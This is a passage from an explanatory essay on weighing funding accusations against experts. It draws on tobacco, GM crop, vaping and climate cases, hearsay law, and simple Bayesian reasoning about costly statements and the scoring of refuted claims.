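The dispute over GM crops has produced a similar case on each side. Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida, had been defending GM crops in public for years when Monsanto gave the university $25,000 for his outreach work in 2014. He had publicly denied ties to the company. In September 2015 the *New York Times* published an account of his emails, which activists had obtained through public records requests. In one he thanked Monsanto and promised "a solid return on the investment". Folta said the money was for travel and workshops and that none of it was for him or his research. The university moved the money to a food pantry. He sued the newspaper, and a federal judge ruled against him in 2019.

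Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, argued that herbicide-tolerant GM crops had led American farmers to use more weedkiller. Until 2012 he was chief scientist of the Organic Center, a research group backed by the organic industry. He then ran a program at Washington State University with money from organic food companies. The *Times* described this funding in the same article as Folta's emails, and critics complained that he didn't always make its extent clear to readers. He had already published the herbicide claim in 2003, and in 1996 he was the lead author of a book for Consumers Union that argued for relying less on chemical pesticides.

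Both men have a good answer to the charge that they sold their opinions. Disclosure is a separate issue, but it affects the test because listeners can't compare the date of an opinion with the date of a payment they don't know about. Concealment also gives them some reason to doubt the speaker's honesty about other things. But it would be a mistake to treat a concealed $25,000 as the source of a view Folta had already been defending for years.

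In 2015 Benbrook also co-wrote a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that called for a new look at labeling GM foods. Some organic companies were campaigning for labels. His herbicide papers estimated how much weedkiller farmers use, so they can't show that he wanted labels before he had organic money. An accuser or defender would have to look for earlier statements about labels.

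Derek Yach seemed to change sides on tobacco. At the World Health Organization, he was a leading architect of the global tobacco control treaty that its member states adopted in 2003. In September 2017 he became head of the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to which Philip Morris International had pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years. The World Health Organization urged governments not to work with the foundation.

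Yach wrote in the *Spectator* in February 2015 that e-cigarettes save lives, two and a half years before the foundation was announced. His silence about them at the World Health Organization isn't suspicious, because modern e-cigarettes had barely been invented when he left. But the foundation also depended on his belief that a tobacco company could pay for trustworthy research if the recipients had strong enough rules to protect their independence. He came to that belief later. In 2001 he had co-written an article about how the industry used science to mislead the public. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but he can't defend the new belief by pointing to a position he held before the money arrived.

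### Dating the view and the money

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sums up *Tome* in four requirements. Two of them carry over directly to funding accusations: the earlier statement has to match the challenged one, and the speaker has to have made it before the supposed motive arose. For an expert whose opinion can shift over the years, it also helps to look at what happened next. That gives four steps:

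1. **Date the tie.** Use the earliest time at which the speaker could have expected to gain, which may be well before the first payment. For Yach, this would be when he began talking to Philip Morris International about a foundation.
2. **Date the earliest clear statement.** It should be something with an independent date, such as an article or a recorded talk. A speaker's recollection of having always thought so counts for much less, because it comes after the accusation.
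3. **Check that the claim is the same.** Little's belief in heredity was not a belief that cigarettes were safe.
4. **Look for changes in strength or scope after the money.** Compare them with what people without the tie were saying over the same years. If everyone became more confident, the evidence probably explains it. Changes can include silence, as when a speaker stops mentioning a drawback that she used to raise.

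The date in the first step is sometimes unclear even when the payments are public. Kennedy admitted that it could be hard to establish when a motive arose, but noted that courts had done so for well over a century. Courts usually had a specific event to look for, such as an arrest or a custody dispute, whereas many motives in scientific or political arguments have no such event.

Reputation can be a motive before any money arrives. A scientist known for a claim has something to lose by abandoning it, even if nobody ever pays her. The AI company founders who warned of catastrophe early, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismissed such warnings early, could all have had that motive before their companies' money was at stake. Ideology is even harder to date, because people often acquire it gradually and when they are young.

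After Fisher's death, his colleagues Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather wrote that anyone who doubted his arguments because of his tobacco consultancy had misjudged him. They thought he took up the question because he disliked puritanism, and perhaps because he had always found comfort in tobacco. If they were right, Fisher was not arguing for the money. But these motives, which were decades older than the consultancy, have no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

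## Statements that cost the speaker something

Some speakers cannot show that they held their view before they were funded, because the money came early or they had never addressed the question before. They may still be able to answer a funding accusation if they have said something that hurts their funders or themselves. Whistleblowers and converts get much of their credibility this way, as do AI employees who gave up shares and AI firms that paused work. American courts have a rule for how much credit such statements deserve.

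### Rule 804(b)(3)

US courts generally don't let a witness repeat what someone else said outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes exceptions for speakers who are unavailable, for instance because they have died or refuse to testify. Part (b)(3) covers statements that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed them, because when made they were "so contrary to the declarant's [speaker's] proprietary or pecuniary interest" or so likely to destroy the speaker's legal claim against someone or expose the speaker to a lawsuit or prosecution. The rule doesn't mention embarrassment or lost friends, which are often the main consequences for someone who publicly changes sides.

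In criminal cases, a confession also needs support from the surrounding circumstances. Some courts had refused to consider independent evidence for or against the confession when they applied this requirement, but they have had to consider it since December 1, 2024, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*.

The U.S. Supreme Court set limits on the rule in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. Harris told a federal agent that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he was supposed to leave it in a dumpster. When the agent began planning a trap there, Harris admitted that he had made up the dumpster story. He then said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car and had turned back and seen the search. Harris refused to testify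 at Williamson's trial, so the agent told the jury what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion accepted the reasoning behind the exception, that even people who are not especially honest seldom incriminate themselves falsely. But she applied it to each remark separately, noting that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris hurt himself when he said he knew there was cocaine in the suitcases, because ignorance was his only defense. Naming Williamson did him little harm and might have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences. Six justices agreed that only the self-damaging remarks qualify for the exception.

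All nine justices voted to set aside the appeals court's judgment, but they disagreed about Harris's statements. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of them, would have excluded everything he said, because the police had caught him with the drugs and even his admissions served to shift the blame. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for three, would have admitted neutral remarks that accompanied a real confession. He would have excluded the whole confession if the government had explicitly offered leniency in return.

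O'Connor's rule applies well to public debate. Suppose a consultant to an oil company says that the planet is warming and that the damage will be small. The first claim goes against his client's interest, so listeners may become less skeptical. But it gives them no reason to trust the second claim, the one his client would pay for.

### Why the cost matters

A statement is good evidence that the speaker believes it if people who don't believe it would rarely make it. Suppose a cigarette executive has to say publicly whether smoking causes cancer. If he believes it does, he says so 20% of the time, because the admission would cost his company money. If he doesn't believe it, he says so only 2% of the time. The admission is therefore ten times as likely if he believes it, so a listener who was 50% sure that he does should become 91% sure.

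His denial is much weaker evidence. He denies the danger 98% of the time if he thinks cigarettes are safe and 80% of the time if he doesn't. The ratio is about 1.2, so hearing the denial raises a listener's probability that he is sincere from 50% to only 55%.

The admission loses its value as evidence if somebody rewards it. If a lenient settlement raised the admission rate to 90% for believers and 80% for disbelievers, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 1.1, even though the executive would use the same words and might look just as contrite.

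A sincere statement can still be wrong, so a speaker's sacrifice can raise a listener's belief in the danger only as far as the speaker's judgment deserves. Suppose the executive knows the research and would believe in the danger 90% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. His unrewarded admission then takes the listener from 50% to about 76% confidence that cigarettes are dangerous. If he had sacrificed so much that nobody could doubt his sincerity, the figure would be 82%. If the speaker instead only followed the newspapers, and would believe in the danger 60% of the time when it was real and 50% of the time when it wasn't, the listener's confidence could never pass 55%, even if the speaker went to prison for the statement.

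### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett was the smallest of the five leading US cigarette makers, with about 2% of the market. Bennett LeBow controlled it through a holding company, Brooke Group. On March 20, 1997, Liggett settled lawsuits by 22 states and admitted that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry markets to minors. No cigarette company had conceded this before. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* quoted Arizona's attorney general as saying that someone was "finally telling the truth".

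*Precedent Setting Tobacco Settlement Announced*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, lists LeBow's public acknowledgment that smoking is addictive and causes cancer among the terms of his settlement with the states. In 1993 he had testified that he didn't believe tobacco was addictive and didn't know whether smoking caused lung cancer, and rival companies released that transcript as soon as he settled. He may have changed his mind in the four years between, but the settlement would have required the same admission if he hadn't.

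Dahiya and Yermack (1999), in *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*, followed the money through three deals:

| Date | What LeBow's side gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Payments to five states and a class action, mostly out of future profits, and help in suing other companies | An end to those suits, and a rise of nearly 20% in Brooke Group's shares relative to the market |
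| March 1997 | The admissions, internal documents, $25 million and up to a quarter of pretax profits for 25 years | An end to 22 states' suits, and another relative rise of about 20% |
| November 1998 | Its more favorable terms from the earlier deals, and three small cigarette brands | $300 million from Philip Morris, and an exemption from payments that cost its rivals an estimated 40 cents a pack |

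The exemption lasted as long as Liggett kept its market share below 1.67%. The three brands had 0.18% of the market and $60 million in annual sales, and Dahiya and Yermack conclude that Philip Morris was really paying LeBow to give up his earlier terms so an industry-wide settlement could go ahead. A dollar invested in Brooke Group in August 1995 was worth $4.35 by the end of September 1999, compared with $1.71 for Philip Morris. In its 2014 annual report, Liggett's owner, now called Vector Group, still named its "cost advantage" under the industry settlement as part of its strategy.

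The promised share of profits also cost less than it seems. Frontline's *1996* reports that Liggett lost $14.6 million before tax that year, so a quarter share of profits would have required no payment. The Los Angeles Times reported a profit of about $8 million, which would have meant a payment of $2 million. Meanwhile, the firm faced lawsuits that could have bankrupted it several times over. LeBow said that the 1997 deal removed the threat of "potentially bankrupting judgments".

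Like Harris, LeBow had been caught with the others and had larger partners to blame. In the three days around the 1997 announcement, the other listed tobacco companies lost about $12 billion in market value relative to the overall market, while Brooke Group gained about $16 million. Michigan's attorney general said of the arrangement, "We got the least important culprit to turn state's evidence".

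Some evidence suggests that LeBow was sincere. According to a pro-Liggett document in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council, he did more than the agreements required. In July 1997 he testified against the industry in a flight attendants' class action that Liggett had not settled, and said under oath that smoking causes disease. Frontline reports that in 1998 the company agreed to help a criminal investigation even though the Justice Department had refused it immunity. Those acts were better evidence of sincerity than the admission, though by then LeBow's whole business depended on good relations with the authorities.

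By 1997 the public learned very little about smoking from the admission about cancer, since the Surgeon General had reached that conclusion 33 years earlier. Liggett's documents were more useful, because a reader could judge their contents without trusting LeBow. Liggett also continued to benefit from cooperating. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that when Judge Kessler ruled against the industry in 2006, she found that Liggett had left the conspiracy in 1997 and exempted it from her penalties.

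### Jeffrey Wigand

Wigand was vice president for research and development at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. In a deposition in Mississippi in November 1995 and an interview on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, he accused the company's former chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, of lying when he told Congress that he did not believe nicotine was addictive. He also said that the company used chemicals to strengthen the effect of nicotine, that its lawyers had altered the minutes of scientific meetings, and that Sandefur had kept coumarin, a flavoring suspected of causing cancer, in pipe tobacco to protect sales.

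Jeffrey Wigand's losses are easier to see than Liggett's. Brown & Williamson sued him for breaking confidentiality agreements. Time's *Tobacco Blues* reports that detectives visited his first wife and an old friend, that he said he had received two death threats, and that he traveled with a guard. His marriage was failing, and he had gone from a corporate career to teaching science and Japanese at a Louisville high school. PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition From New York PR* reports that the company's publicist helped prepare a dossier of several hundred pages on his alleged misconduct. Brown & Williamson dropped the lawsuit only as a condition of the industry's proposed settlement with the states in June 1997.

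Some things reduced Wigand's losses. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Case Marked by Series of Sound Bites* notes that he kept a six-figure salary as severance for some time after he was fired, and that CBS was paying his legal fees. His lawyer, Richard Scruggs, was also leading Mississippi's case against the industry. A Brown & Williamson lawyer told The Clarion-Ledger (1999) that he wanted to ask about payments to Wigand from a former lawyer for a cancer victim's family that was suing over secondhand smoke. Even so, these benefits don't seem to come close to what Wigand lost, so the accusation that he spoke out for the money is weak.

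But money isn't the only motive for a false accusation. The company had fired him, and an angry former employee might accept large losses to hurt it. Brown & Williamson objected to his talking at all, so it would have sued him and hired detectives whether his story was true or false. Such retaliation separates honest speakers from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones have less reason to risk it, and resentment can be a strong reason.

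Wigand was also wrong about some things. *Insider Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*, a hostile article in Legal Newsline, reports that he testified in 1995 that Brown & Williamson put rat poison in pipe tobacco. He later called this "scientifically incorrect" under oath. The additive, coumarin, is chemically related to some rat poisons. He had no obvious reason to lie about this, but a sincere witness can still exaggerate. His main claims were safer to believe because company documents supported them. Time cites some showing that executives knew as early as 1963 that nicotine was addictive.

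### Richard Muller

Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that poorly placed thermometers, growing cities and selective use of data had distorted the record of global warming. In 2010 he started the Berkeley Earth project to recalculate it. The project's first funding came to about $620,000, including about $150,000 from a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose family's foundations had paid for much climate skepticism. In October 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which agreed with the existing records. In July 2012 Muller went further in the *New York Times*, calling himself a converted skeptic and saying that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming.

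Newspapers emphasized the Koch connection, but it is unclear what Muller lost. He kept his university post, and a converted skeptic gets more attention than a scientist who agreed all along. He was also less of a convert than the headlines suggested. In a 2003 magazine column, he wrote that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably turn out to be the greatest pollutant in human history. His doubts had mostly concerned particular graphs and the quality of the temperature data.

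Muller's 2011 result is still good evidence, even if he lost little by publishing it, because it went against what he and one of his funders might have hoped to find. If bad thermometers had created the apparent warming, this team was unusually likely to say so. Its agreement with the existing records is therefore strong evidence, for the same reason that a company scientist's private report against the company's own product is. The team also published its data and methods, so critics could look for mistakes. Anthony Watts, a prominent skeptic blogger, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the project found, then rejected the result in October.

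The 2012 claim about the cause of warming deserves less credit. It rested mainly on how well a curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperatures, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the earlier papers, declined to be an author of the 2012 paper. The conclusion was close to the mainstream view, and other researchers had much stronger evidence for that view.

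### Mark Lynas

Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped tear up fields of GM crops in the 1990s. He had changed his mind by 2011, when he defended GM crops in a book. At the Oxford Farming Conference in January 2013, he apologized for tearing up the fields and said that he had been wrong and that GM crops were safe. Old allies called him a traitor.

The usual suspicion is that the biotechnology industry influenced Lynas. Papers leaked in 2011 showed that its European lobby group hoped to recruit him as an "ambassador", but he said he hadn't signed up. He later worked with the Cornell Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology and which the Gates Foundation launched with a $5.6 million grant in 2014. That work came after he changed his mind, so it can't easily explain the change. A writer might still foresee that a famous change of mind would bring invitations, and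 the speech did make him better known.

Lynas's earlier activism is the better reason for caution. He risked arrest when he destroyed GM crops and lost friends when he later defended them, and he can't have been right both times. In the speech he admitted that he had campaigned against the technology without reading the scientific papers on it. He had read more by 2013, which makes his second opinion the better one, but that is a reason to consult the research he read. Lynas is not a plant scientist, and his loss of friends is not further evidence for what the studies found.

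### Four questions about a costly statement

A listener who hears that someone spoke against their own interest can ask:

1. **What did the speaker lose?** It should be possible to name a sum, a job, a legal protection or a set of relationships. A concession can be too small to hurt. By the mid-1990s tobacco lawyers were freely saying that everybody knew smoking was risky. This sounds like an admission, but it helped them argue that smokers had chosen the risk.
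2. **Was it really lost?** Compare what happened with what would have happened if the speaker had kept quiet. Liggett gave up a share of profits it barely had and escaped suits that could have destroyed it. The comparison should use what the speaker could have expected at the time, since Wigand could not have known in 1995 that the company would drop its suit.
3. **Who else gained?** Rivals, plaintiffs' lawyers, a new employer or a political movement may have rewarded the statement or helped the speaker make it. If they would have paid for it whether or not it was true, the cost proves little.
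4. **Is the costly part the disputed part?** When LeBow said that smoking causes cancer, he was admitting something about his own product. When he said that the industry marketed to minors, he was also accusing much larger competitors, and only the part about Liggett's own conduct earns the extra trust. The rest needs other evidence, such as the documents he handed over.

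## Factual claims that were later refuted

Wigand was wrong about the rat poison, though he seems to have believed it. A single mistake like that is weak evidence about a witness, but a run of mistakes can be strong evidence, and anyone can look for one without seeing private files or guessing at motives. The test is to collect the checkable claims a speaker has made, find out which ones failed, and ask whether the failures tend to favor the speaker's funder and whether the speaker corrected them.

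The number of refuted claims matters less than their direction or what the speaker did about them. A scientist who publishes a lot on a hard question will get more things wrong than one who publishes little, but mistakes that mostly favor the funder are harder to excuse. If a biased speaker's mistakes favor the funder 90% of the time and an unbiased speaker's do so half the time, five mistakes out of five in the funder's favor are about 19 times as likely from the biased speaker. Three in the funder's favor and two against are about four times as likely from the unbiased one. The mistakes have to be separate, since five articles that repeat one bad figure contain only one mistake.

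Correcting a false claim goes slightly against the speaker's own interest. Someone who merely speaks for a funder has little reason to do it, because the claim stays useful to the funder until the public learns that it is false. Corrections deserve the most credit when they come quickly, without pressure, and as publicly as the original claim.

### "Not proven" after 1964

The cigarette companies' main claim was that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer. This claim is hard to judge true or false, because a speaker can always ask for more proof. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians responded in 1959. They agreed that further study could still teach something, but said it would be a novelty in science to refuse to judge the existing evidence until the last piece was in.

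The Surgeon General's 1964 report gives a reasonable date for judging whether a claim had been refuted. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* quotes its conclusion that smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men", with an effect that far outweighed all other factors. The data for women were less extensive but pointed the same way. So a spokesman who called the question unsettled in 1965 contradicted the evidence on men but not the evidence on women.

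From then until Liggett's settlement in 1997, the companies made errors about cancer that all understated the danger, and did not correct them. A listener in 1975 couldn't see the files that later proved the companies knew their claims were false, but the public record already showed that their statements about smoking could not be trusted.

### Séralini's rats

Gilles-Éric Séralini's best-known study appeared in September 2012, with photographs of rats carrying large tumors. His group fed rats NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates Roundup, for two years. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes 200 rats, divided by sex into groups of ten. For each sex, three groups ate different amounts of the maize, three ate maize that had been sprayed with Roundup, three drank water containing Roundup, and one control group ate ordinary maize.

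The paper reported that females in the treated groups died two to three times as often as the controls and developed more mammary tumors. Five of the ten control females had such tumors, compared with 72 of the 90 treated females, an average of eight in each group of ten. But if the diet had no effect, chance alone would put a treated group at least this far above the controls about 17% of the time. All nine treated groups did worse than the control group, but these results were not independent, because every group was compared with the same ten rats. If those ten happened to be unusually healthy, every treated group would look sick.

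The effects also didn't rise steadily with the dose. Severe kidney disease affected six of ten males at the lowest dose of Roundup in water, but three of ten both at the highest dose and in the control group. Séralini's group suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, an effect that need not grow with the dose. That explanation is possible, but it makes the claim harder to refute.

They defended the small groups by saying that they were following up a 90-day Monsanto study, with the same strain of rat and the same number of animals analyzed per group. They added that international guidelines for long-term toxicity studies require blood tests on only ten rats per sex in each group. That is a fair defense of the blood tests but not of the tumor findings, which made the headlines, because a proper cancer study uses 50 rats per group. They said they had no reason to expect cancer when they planned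 the work.

Nicole (2012) reports in *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* that the European Food Safety Authority judged the design and statistics of Séralini's GE corn study too poor for use in safety assessment. She also says that journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to promise not to consult outside experts before publication. Séralini's group said this was to prevent leaks, but it also meant the first stories ran without independent criticism.

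The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud. *Post retraction citations in context* quotes his reason, that "no definitive conclusions can be reached with this small sample size". Séralini's group took this as vindicating their data. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, they complain that the editor knew about the limitations when he accepted the paper. They have a point, since journals publish many inconclusive studies and rarely retract them for that reason. Another journal republished the paper in June 2014, with an editor's note that republication implied no judgment of its content.

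Larger studies did more to settle the question. Partly because of the controversy, the European Commission paid for a new two-year trial of NK603. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, used at least 40 rats of each sex in every group and coded the feed so that the laboratory didn't know which was which. Séralini's study had used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop mammary and pituitary tumors whatever they eat. The new trial used Wistar Han rats, which have fewer spontaneous tumors in most organs. It found no adverse effects from the maize, sprayed or unsprayed. GMO90+, a French trial that fed NK603 to rats for six months, also found no biologically meaningful effects.

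Neither trial put Roundup in the drinking water. Séralini's most striking result was that 28 of the 30 females that drank it developed mammary tumors. So the trials refute his claim about the maize but do little to test his claim about the herbicide, which still rests on 30 treated rats and ten controls.

Séralini does badly on the other two questions. His study's errors suited the campaigning foundation that backed it, and he chairs the scientific board of CRIIGEN, a French group critical of genetic engineering. When critics attacked the paper, he and his co-authors repeated their own arguments and, according to *Advocacy Science*, pointed to the critics' industry ties. Those ties had no bearing on whether ten control rats were enough.

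### Two errors about vaping

In June 2019 Dharma Bhatta and Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, used a large federal survey to report in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* that people who vaped every day were about twice as likely as others to have had a heart attack. Brad Rodu, a University of Louisville professor who has received research support from tobacco companies, checked the dates in the survey. He reported that most of the 38 e-cigarette users who had suffered a heart attack had it before they started vaping, on average ten years before. Vaping could not have caused those earlier heart attacks, and smokers who survive a heart attack have a good reason to switch to e-cigarettes.

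The journal retracted the paper in February 2020. Its editors said that reviewers had raised the question of timing before publication, and that nobody had made sure Bhatta and Glantz dealt with it. The editors had later asked for an analysis based on when each person began to vape. Bhatta and Glantz agreed, but missed the deadline because they no longer had access to the restricted data. Glantz blamed pressure from e-cigarette interests. Rodu's tie was real, but anyone with the survey data could check his objection.

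Money is a poor explanation for the mistake. Glantz had fought the tobacco industry for decades on mostly public funds, and someone with that history may be slow to question a result that fits his convictions by making the industry's products look dangerous. His response was more worrying than the mistake, because he could have conceded the point about the order of events.

The retraction didn't show that vaping is safe for the heart. *Cardiovascular Consequences of E-Cigarettes*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of nine studies covering nearly a million people, in which e-cigarette users had 44% higher odds of a heart attack. Some of those studies were one-off surveys, though, which can have the same problem with timing. Alzahrani (2024), in *Correction*, softened a similar claim, changing a statement that vaping "increases" the risk of heart attack among people who never smoked to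 "may increase" and dropping stroke from the sentence. *Questionable Effects of Electronic Cigarette Use on Cardiovascular Diseases* reran his analysis on the same survey data and found no link with stroke or coronary heart disease. Bhatta and Glantz's evidence failed, but whether vaping causes heart attacks is still an open question, so it would be wrong to score their conclusion as refuted.

The second error was about the cause of severe lung injuries among young Americans who vaped, who began arriving in hospitals in the summer of 2019. *EVALI*, a case report named after the condition's acronym, gives a final count of 2,807 hospitalizations or deaths by February 2020, including 68 confirmed deaths. Newspapers and health officials at first blamed vaping in general, and in September 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to consider avoiding e-cigarettes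 altogether.

The evidence soon pointed more narrowly to products containing THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis. Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid*, tested lung fluid from 29 patients in ten states and found vitamin E acetate, an oily additive that dealers used to thicken THC, in every sample. According to *Demographic, Product, and Substance-Use Characteristics of Hospitalized Patients*, a CDC report from December 2019, 80% of patients said they had used THC products, many of them counterfeit. Taylor, Wiens and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients*, found that 53 of 58 Minnesota patients had obtained THC from informal sources such as friends and dealers.

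The early warning was reasonable because many patients had used nicotine products as well as THC, and nobody yet knew the cause. Trade groups for nicotine e-cigarettes blamed black-market THC from early on and were mostly right, but they would have said so whether or not it was true, so their claim was weak evidence in August 2019. The CDC revised its account within about three months, and by January 2020 its advice focused on THC products.

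*Pulmonary Toxicity and the Pathophysiology of Electronic Cigarette, or Vaping Product, Use*, a review from January 2020, still suggested that most users of nicotine or THC vapes had some hidden lung reaction and that the known cases were the "tip of the iceberg". In 2019 it was true that vaping was injuring people's lungs, because people do vape THC, but mostly false that the e-cigarettes sold in shops were causing the outbreak. A campaigner against nicotine e-cigarettes who kept using the first claim to suggest the second would have misled people without saying anything false.

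### The satellite temperature record

Roy Spencer and John Christy, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, published the first climate record from satellites in 1990. It combined measurements from a series of weather satellites of the microwaves that oxygen in the air emits, which vary in strength with temperature. Through the 1990s the record showed little or no warming of the lower atmosphere, while thermometers on the ground showed a good deal. Skeptics used the difference to question climate models and sometimes the warming itself. *More satellite stuff* (2005), a post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, criticizes Christy for relying on the faulty data when he testified to the Senate.

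The satellites sank by more than 15 kilometers in total between 1979 and 1998, which changed the angle at which they viewed the earth. They also drifted, so they passed over each place at a different time of day. *MSU Tropospheric Temperatures* (Christy, Spencer and Braswell, 2000) describes the corrections up to 1998, and the table adds the one from 2005. The fourth figure is the net change in that revision minus the effect of lost height.

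| Problem corrected | Who found it | Effect on the warming trend, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite's drift | Spencer and Christy's team | −0.03 |
| Another satellite's drift, and seasonal instrument errors | Spencer and Christy's team | +0.03 |
| Loss of height | Wentz and Schabel, at the company Remote Sensing Systems | almost +0.10 |
| Drift, instrument temperature and calibration | Mostly Spencer and Christy's team | about −0.07 |
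| Mistake in the drift correction | Mears and Wentz, at the same company | +0.035 |

These errors went both ways, which is what we would expect from honest people with difficult instruments. But the corrections the team found itself lowered the trend by about 0.07 in total, while the two that outsiders found raised it by about 0.13. RealClimate adds that the last mistake was a simple sign error that entered the record in 1998, while Christy and Spencer were responding to Wentz and Schabel.

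These errors can be explained without reference to funding. According to UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026), Christy and Spencer receive no research funding from oil or coal companies, and all of their climate research money comes from federal and state grants. That is their own account, but the explanation doesn't depend on its being complete. People check a result harder when it surprises them. Christy and Spencer doubted that the warming was as large as the models implied, so a low trend probably gave them less reason to look again. Their critics expected the larger warming and looked for whatever was hiding it. Between them, the two teams found errors that either might have missed alone.

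The corrections are to Christy and Spencer's credit. In 2003 they gave the rival team part of their computer code, though not all of it. In congressional testimony, Christy (2006) recalls that when the team asked to publish one of the files, he replied, "Oh what the heck". The testimony also reprints his and Spencer's letter to *Science* admitting the mistake and thanking the people who found it. Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005), from a blog often critical of climate scientists, reproduces a notice that credits Mears and Wentz by name, dated August 7, 2005, four days before their paper came out online.

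The letter played down the size of the error. It correctly noted that the change was within the published margin of 0.05°C per decade, but the trend had risen by 40%, from about 0.088 to 0.123°C per decade. *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006), a U.S. Climate Change Science Program report with authors from both teams, concluded that the significant discrepancy between surface and satellite records no longer existed, though some disagreement remained in the tropics. Christy signed the report and told Congress that he would have preferred weaker wording. By May 2026 the trend in his and Spencer's record was 0.16°C per decade (Spencer, 2026).

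### What nobody can score yet

A forecast about an event that hasn't happened doesn't belong on either list. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of some disaster within ten years and another gives 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen in that time, the first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, which is very weak evidence for the second expert's estimate over the first, although newspapers will probably say the first expert was wrong. Both AI camps depend heavily on forecasts like these.

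An accuser can mislead by choosing which errors to list, even when every claim is checkable. Suppose a scientist has made 20 mistakes in a long career, ten that helped her funder and ten that hurt it. If an opponent lists only the ten that helped, that list is more than 350 times as likely if she is biased as if she is not, using the same percentages as before. The full list is much more likely if she is unbiased. Checking the opponent's items won't reveal the omission, because each one is accurate.

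Labels can have the same effect. In 2007 Stephen McIntyre, who runs the Climate Audit blog, found an error in NASA's temperature record for the United States. It had little effect on the global figures but a significant one on the US average, and NASA's defenders called the resulting change in the ranking of warm years very minor. In Climate Audit's *Does Hansen's Error "Matter"?* (2007), McIntyre asked readers to imagine that Spencer and Christy had made a similar error in the opposite direction, and doubted that RealClimate would have been so relaxed about it. It is worth asking whether any error on a list, including those McIntyre emphasized, would have been judged the same way if it had favored the other side.

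### A fair way to keep score

A scorer should list a speaker's claims before checking any of them. The scorer should choose sources by a rule, such as every newspaper article and piece of legislative testimony by the speaker over five years, and record each statement specific enough to be wrong, along with its date and what would refute it. Otherwise the scorer will tend to start from famous failures and conclude that the speaker is always wrong.

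The European rat trial came fairly close to this. *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion* describes plans to publish the project's design as well as its results. At a meeting in Vienna in December 2014, people from outside the project pressed for a trial with 50% maize in the feed, and the researchers ran one. Critics who had a say in the design had fewer grounds to reject the results.

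The same rule should then apply to the other side, over the same years and kinds of source. It helps if the person checking a claim doesn't know who made it, as in Pisinger and colleagues' count of e-cigarette studies. Anyone who finds this too much work can check ten claims from each side, chosen by a rule.

Each failed claim is listed with a note of whom the error suited, when the evidence turned against it, who found the problem, and what the speaker did next. A speaker who repeats a claim two years after a clear refutation should score worse than one who made three mistakes and fixed them. The notes should also include any retraction and the reason for it, but a retracted claim should stay marked as open until better evidence settles it.

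The accusers made errors too. The RealClimate post that attacked Christy and Spencer's letter said their error margin covered only the statistical fit of the trend line. A reader replied that it was meant to cover uncertainty in how they had built the record. The blogger conceded this and added a correction, which is still in the post.

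## Agreement with experts who have no stake

Scoring a speaker's past claims takes a lot of work, and it can't settle claims that nobody can check yet. Asking whether qualified people without the financial tie hold the same view is often more useful. If they do, the speaker's motive matters little. A cardiologist paid by an aspirin maker who says that aspirin helps people who have had a heart attack is saying what nearly any unpaid cardiologist would say. If most unpaid cardiologists disagreed, his pay would be a much better explanation for his claim.

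### Four witnesses or one

Suppose an expert would assert a claim 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who was 50% confident in the claim becomes 75% confident after hearing her. If four such experts each study the evidence separately and all assert the claim, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the listener becomes almost 99% confident. If three of the four only repeat what the first one told them, like the followers of Goldman's guru, each of their ratios is 1, so the total is still 3 and the listener stays at 75%.

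Real experts usually fall somewhere between copying and independence. Suppose each of the other three copies the first expert half the time and judges for herself the other half. Once the first expert has asserted the claim, each of the others will agree 87.5% of the time if it is true and 62.5% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 1.4. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 8, which brings the listener to 89% confidence. Copying half the time reduces the group's combined ratio by about nine-tenths compared with full independence.

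Adding a hired speaker with a ratio of 1 doesn't change any of these totals. Four independent experts still have a combined ratio of 81.

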